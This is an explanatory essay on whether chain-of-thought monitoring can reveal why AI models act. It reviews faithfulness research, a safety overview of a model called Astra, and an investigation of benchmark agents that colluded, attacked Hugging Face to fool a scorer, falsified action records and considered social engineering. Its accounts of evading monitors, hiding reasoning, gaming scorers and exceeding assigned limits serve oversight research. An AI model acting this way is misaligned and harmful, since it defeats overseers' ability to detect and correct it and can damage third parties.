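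The score would be the same even if all 24 flags were on attempts that would have ended in B anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier measure of sensitivity, which can rise without the monitor getting better at detecting the answers that the intervention caused. An overseer therefore cannot rely on such an average to learn why the model gave a particular answer.

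### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

Monitorability depends partly on faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews the early evidence against faithfulness. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that justified the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

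Lanham and colleagues' experiment resembles the edits to Leela's and DRC's activations, and a null result is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have worked out the answer again in another way. In an objection cited in the review, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

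Planted cues are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no cues added. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of questions. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general leaning towards "yes" could explain both answers better than the written arguments do. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

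*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training. The study used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user, on one multiple-choice benchmark. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since a model can seem faithful in what it writes but be hard to monitor because it omits an important influence.

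Defenders of monitoring reply that a hint on a multiple-choice question is an easy case for concealment, because the model can follow it without writing anything. If a task requires written reasoning, as the multiplication did, the model can leave less out. OpenAI's tests give this some support, since the company found no sign that Astra could write ordinary, unrelated text that hid the reasoning it needed for a task.

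But a model that needs to write out its reasoning for one part of a task can still leave out other influences on its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) accepts that a chain of thought cannot reflect every detail of the computation and tests only whether a monitor can identify the key factors behind the answer. It demonstrates failures even when the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. For example, a model might have to write out a dose calculation line by line but need no text to let the patient's stated preference decide which drug to calculate for. Its chain of thought would then contain the genuine calculation but not the reason for choosing the drug.

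### GPT-6 Astra: less to read, and more control over it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important safety facts about Astra. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may find reasoning in its own style easier to interpret.

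Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two others, where the intervention shifted Astra's answers overall but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent argument for each answer.

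The models' wording also mattered. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of dividing code into modules, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that looks for admissions can miss a workaround described in euphemisms, whether or not the model meant to hide it.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the intervention more often. On another, Astra scored higher because it hid a forbidden action less skilfully, and on two more the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more open.

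OpenAI also measures *controllability*, a model's ability to change the form or content of its reasoning on request. The test pairs ordinary problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this ability could in principle make its reasoning look harmless. However, across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and monitoring test compared. High controllability is a warning sign, but it does not measure how much less effective monitoring has already become.

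Astra's controllability rose during RL training, unlike that of earlier models, and OpenAI does not yet know why. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that the network's architecture does not explain the difference between the models. As controllability rose, Astra also got better at doing tasks without written reasoning.

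When OpenAI told models to avoid detection in adversarial tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, but the range of such misbehaviour grows as models do more without writing out their reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests found it better behaved. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. The second explanation is more plausible for deception than for actions such as deleting data, which appear in the record whatever the model writes.

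OpenAI expects that a few more declines of this size would make it much less confident in its current monitors. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI is now looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations. Overseers who used such monitors on language models would face the same questions about probes that arose with chess and Sokoban networks.

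### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

The most detailed attempt to learn a group of agents' aims from their reasoning followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

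METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, though someone who saw only the intrusion might reasonably have concluded that the agents were stealing answers. The agents had already discovered how to generate the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. According to METR, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could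 have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

To estimate individual motives, the investigators had a language model tag the reasons expressed by each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
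| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR considers these motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might look for another agent's records to learn how the scorer had judged them.

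### How far the verdict depended on the reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the team analysed the agents' reasons for joining "in their CoT". The table and the 60% figure therefore depend on the reasoning text and on a language model's interpretation of it.

Evidence outside the chains of thought also supports the broader conclusion. Messages between agents described the supposed scorer, and most of the activity in the day and a half before the attack concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their runs early so others could learn how the scoring worked. An action-only monitor could have detected all this. Without the reasoning, the investigators might still have worked out what the group was trying to do, but they would have known much less about why individual agents joined.

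Nobody tested the agents' motives experimentally, for example by telling new agents how the scoring worked and seeing whether they still attacked. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. One episode during the incident is a weak substitute for such a test. A coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the programs it had to break into, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

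Reading the transcripts was also unreliable. They were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled the researchers. They had no time to check the motive tags carefully. The results also depended on the criteria used. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

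About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and some agents commented in their reasoning that the falsification had worked, which helped to correct the record. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If a company penalized models for writing about cheating, the models might learn to stop writing about it but still cheat.

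### The same five questions, put to text

Unlike the readouts from game agents, a chain of thought can give a reason in terms that people use. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wrote that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access) and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent objected on those grounds, and the first dropped the idea. MuZero's search tree also records rejected options, but only with visit counts and value estimates, and the CoinRun agent's value estimate came with no reasons.

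Text also makes new questions much easier to investigate. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. A probe for that concept would have needed labelled examples and a new round of training. Agents also mention things that the overseer may not have planned to study. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and concluded that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence of good alignment. An overseer could not have found that reason to doubt the test in a saliency map or value estimate. At the scale of the METR investigation, though, another model reads the transcripts, so people mostly learn about the things they ask it to look for.

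A search of the reasoning that finds little is also hard to interpret. METR's searches found only a few weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. The agents may rarely have had that aim, may have had it without writing it down, or the model doing the search may have missed it. A probe that finds nothing leaves similar uncertainty.

Chain-of-thought tests have no close equivalent to the Sokoban result, in which reading a plan raised the accuracy of predicting the next five moves from 40% to 87%. Most of them test for a single property of a whole answer or run. A model can also write down a consideration and then not act on it, much as Leela's network sometimes found the winning move and then chose another. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it could reach targets outside its assignment. In a subset of runs chosen because violations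 were more likely, Astra considered the limits of its assignment every time but still often broke them.

As with the coin in CoinRun, one controlled change showed how much a particular factor mattered, which reading alone had not. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the task description did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the description explicitly ruled it out.

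The reasoning can also state a consideration plainly without showing whether it caused the action. Astra frequently wrote that the environment might be a simulation, but the institute does not yet know whether that affected Astra's decision to attack and is running further experiments. OpenAI counts cases in which a model appears to act on its reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, but acknowledges that this judgement is "necessarily not causal".

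Reading a chain of thought takes less specialist skill than decoding DRC's channels, but it still requires access and money. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The agents wrote in a clipped style, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts, so readers of the report rely on paraphrases for much of the evidence. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.
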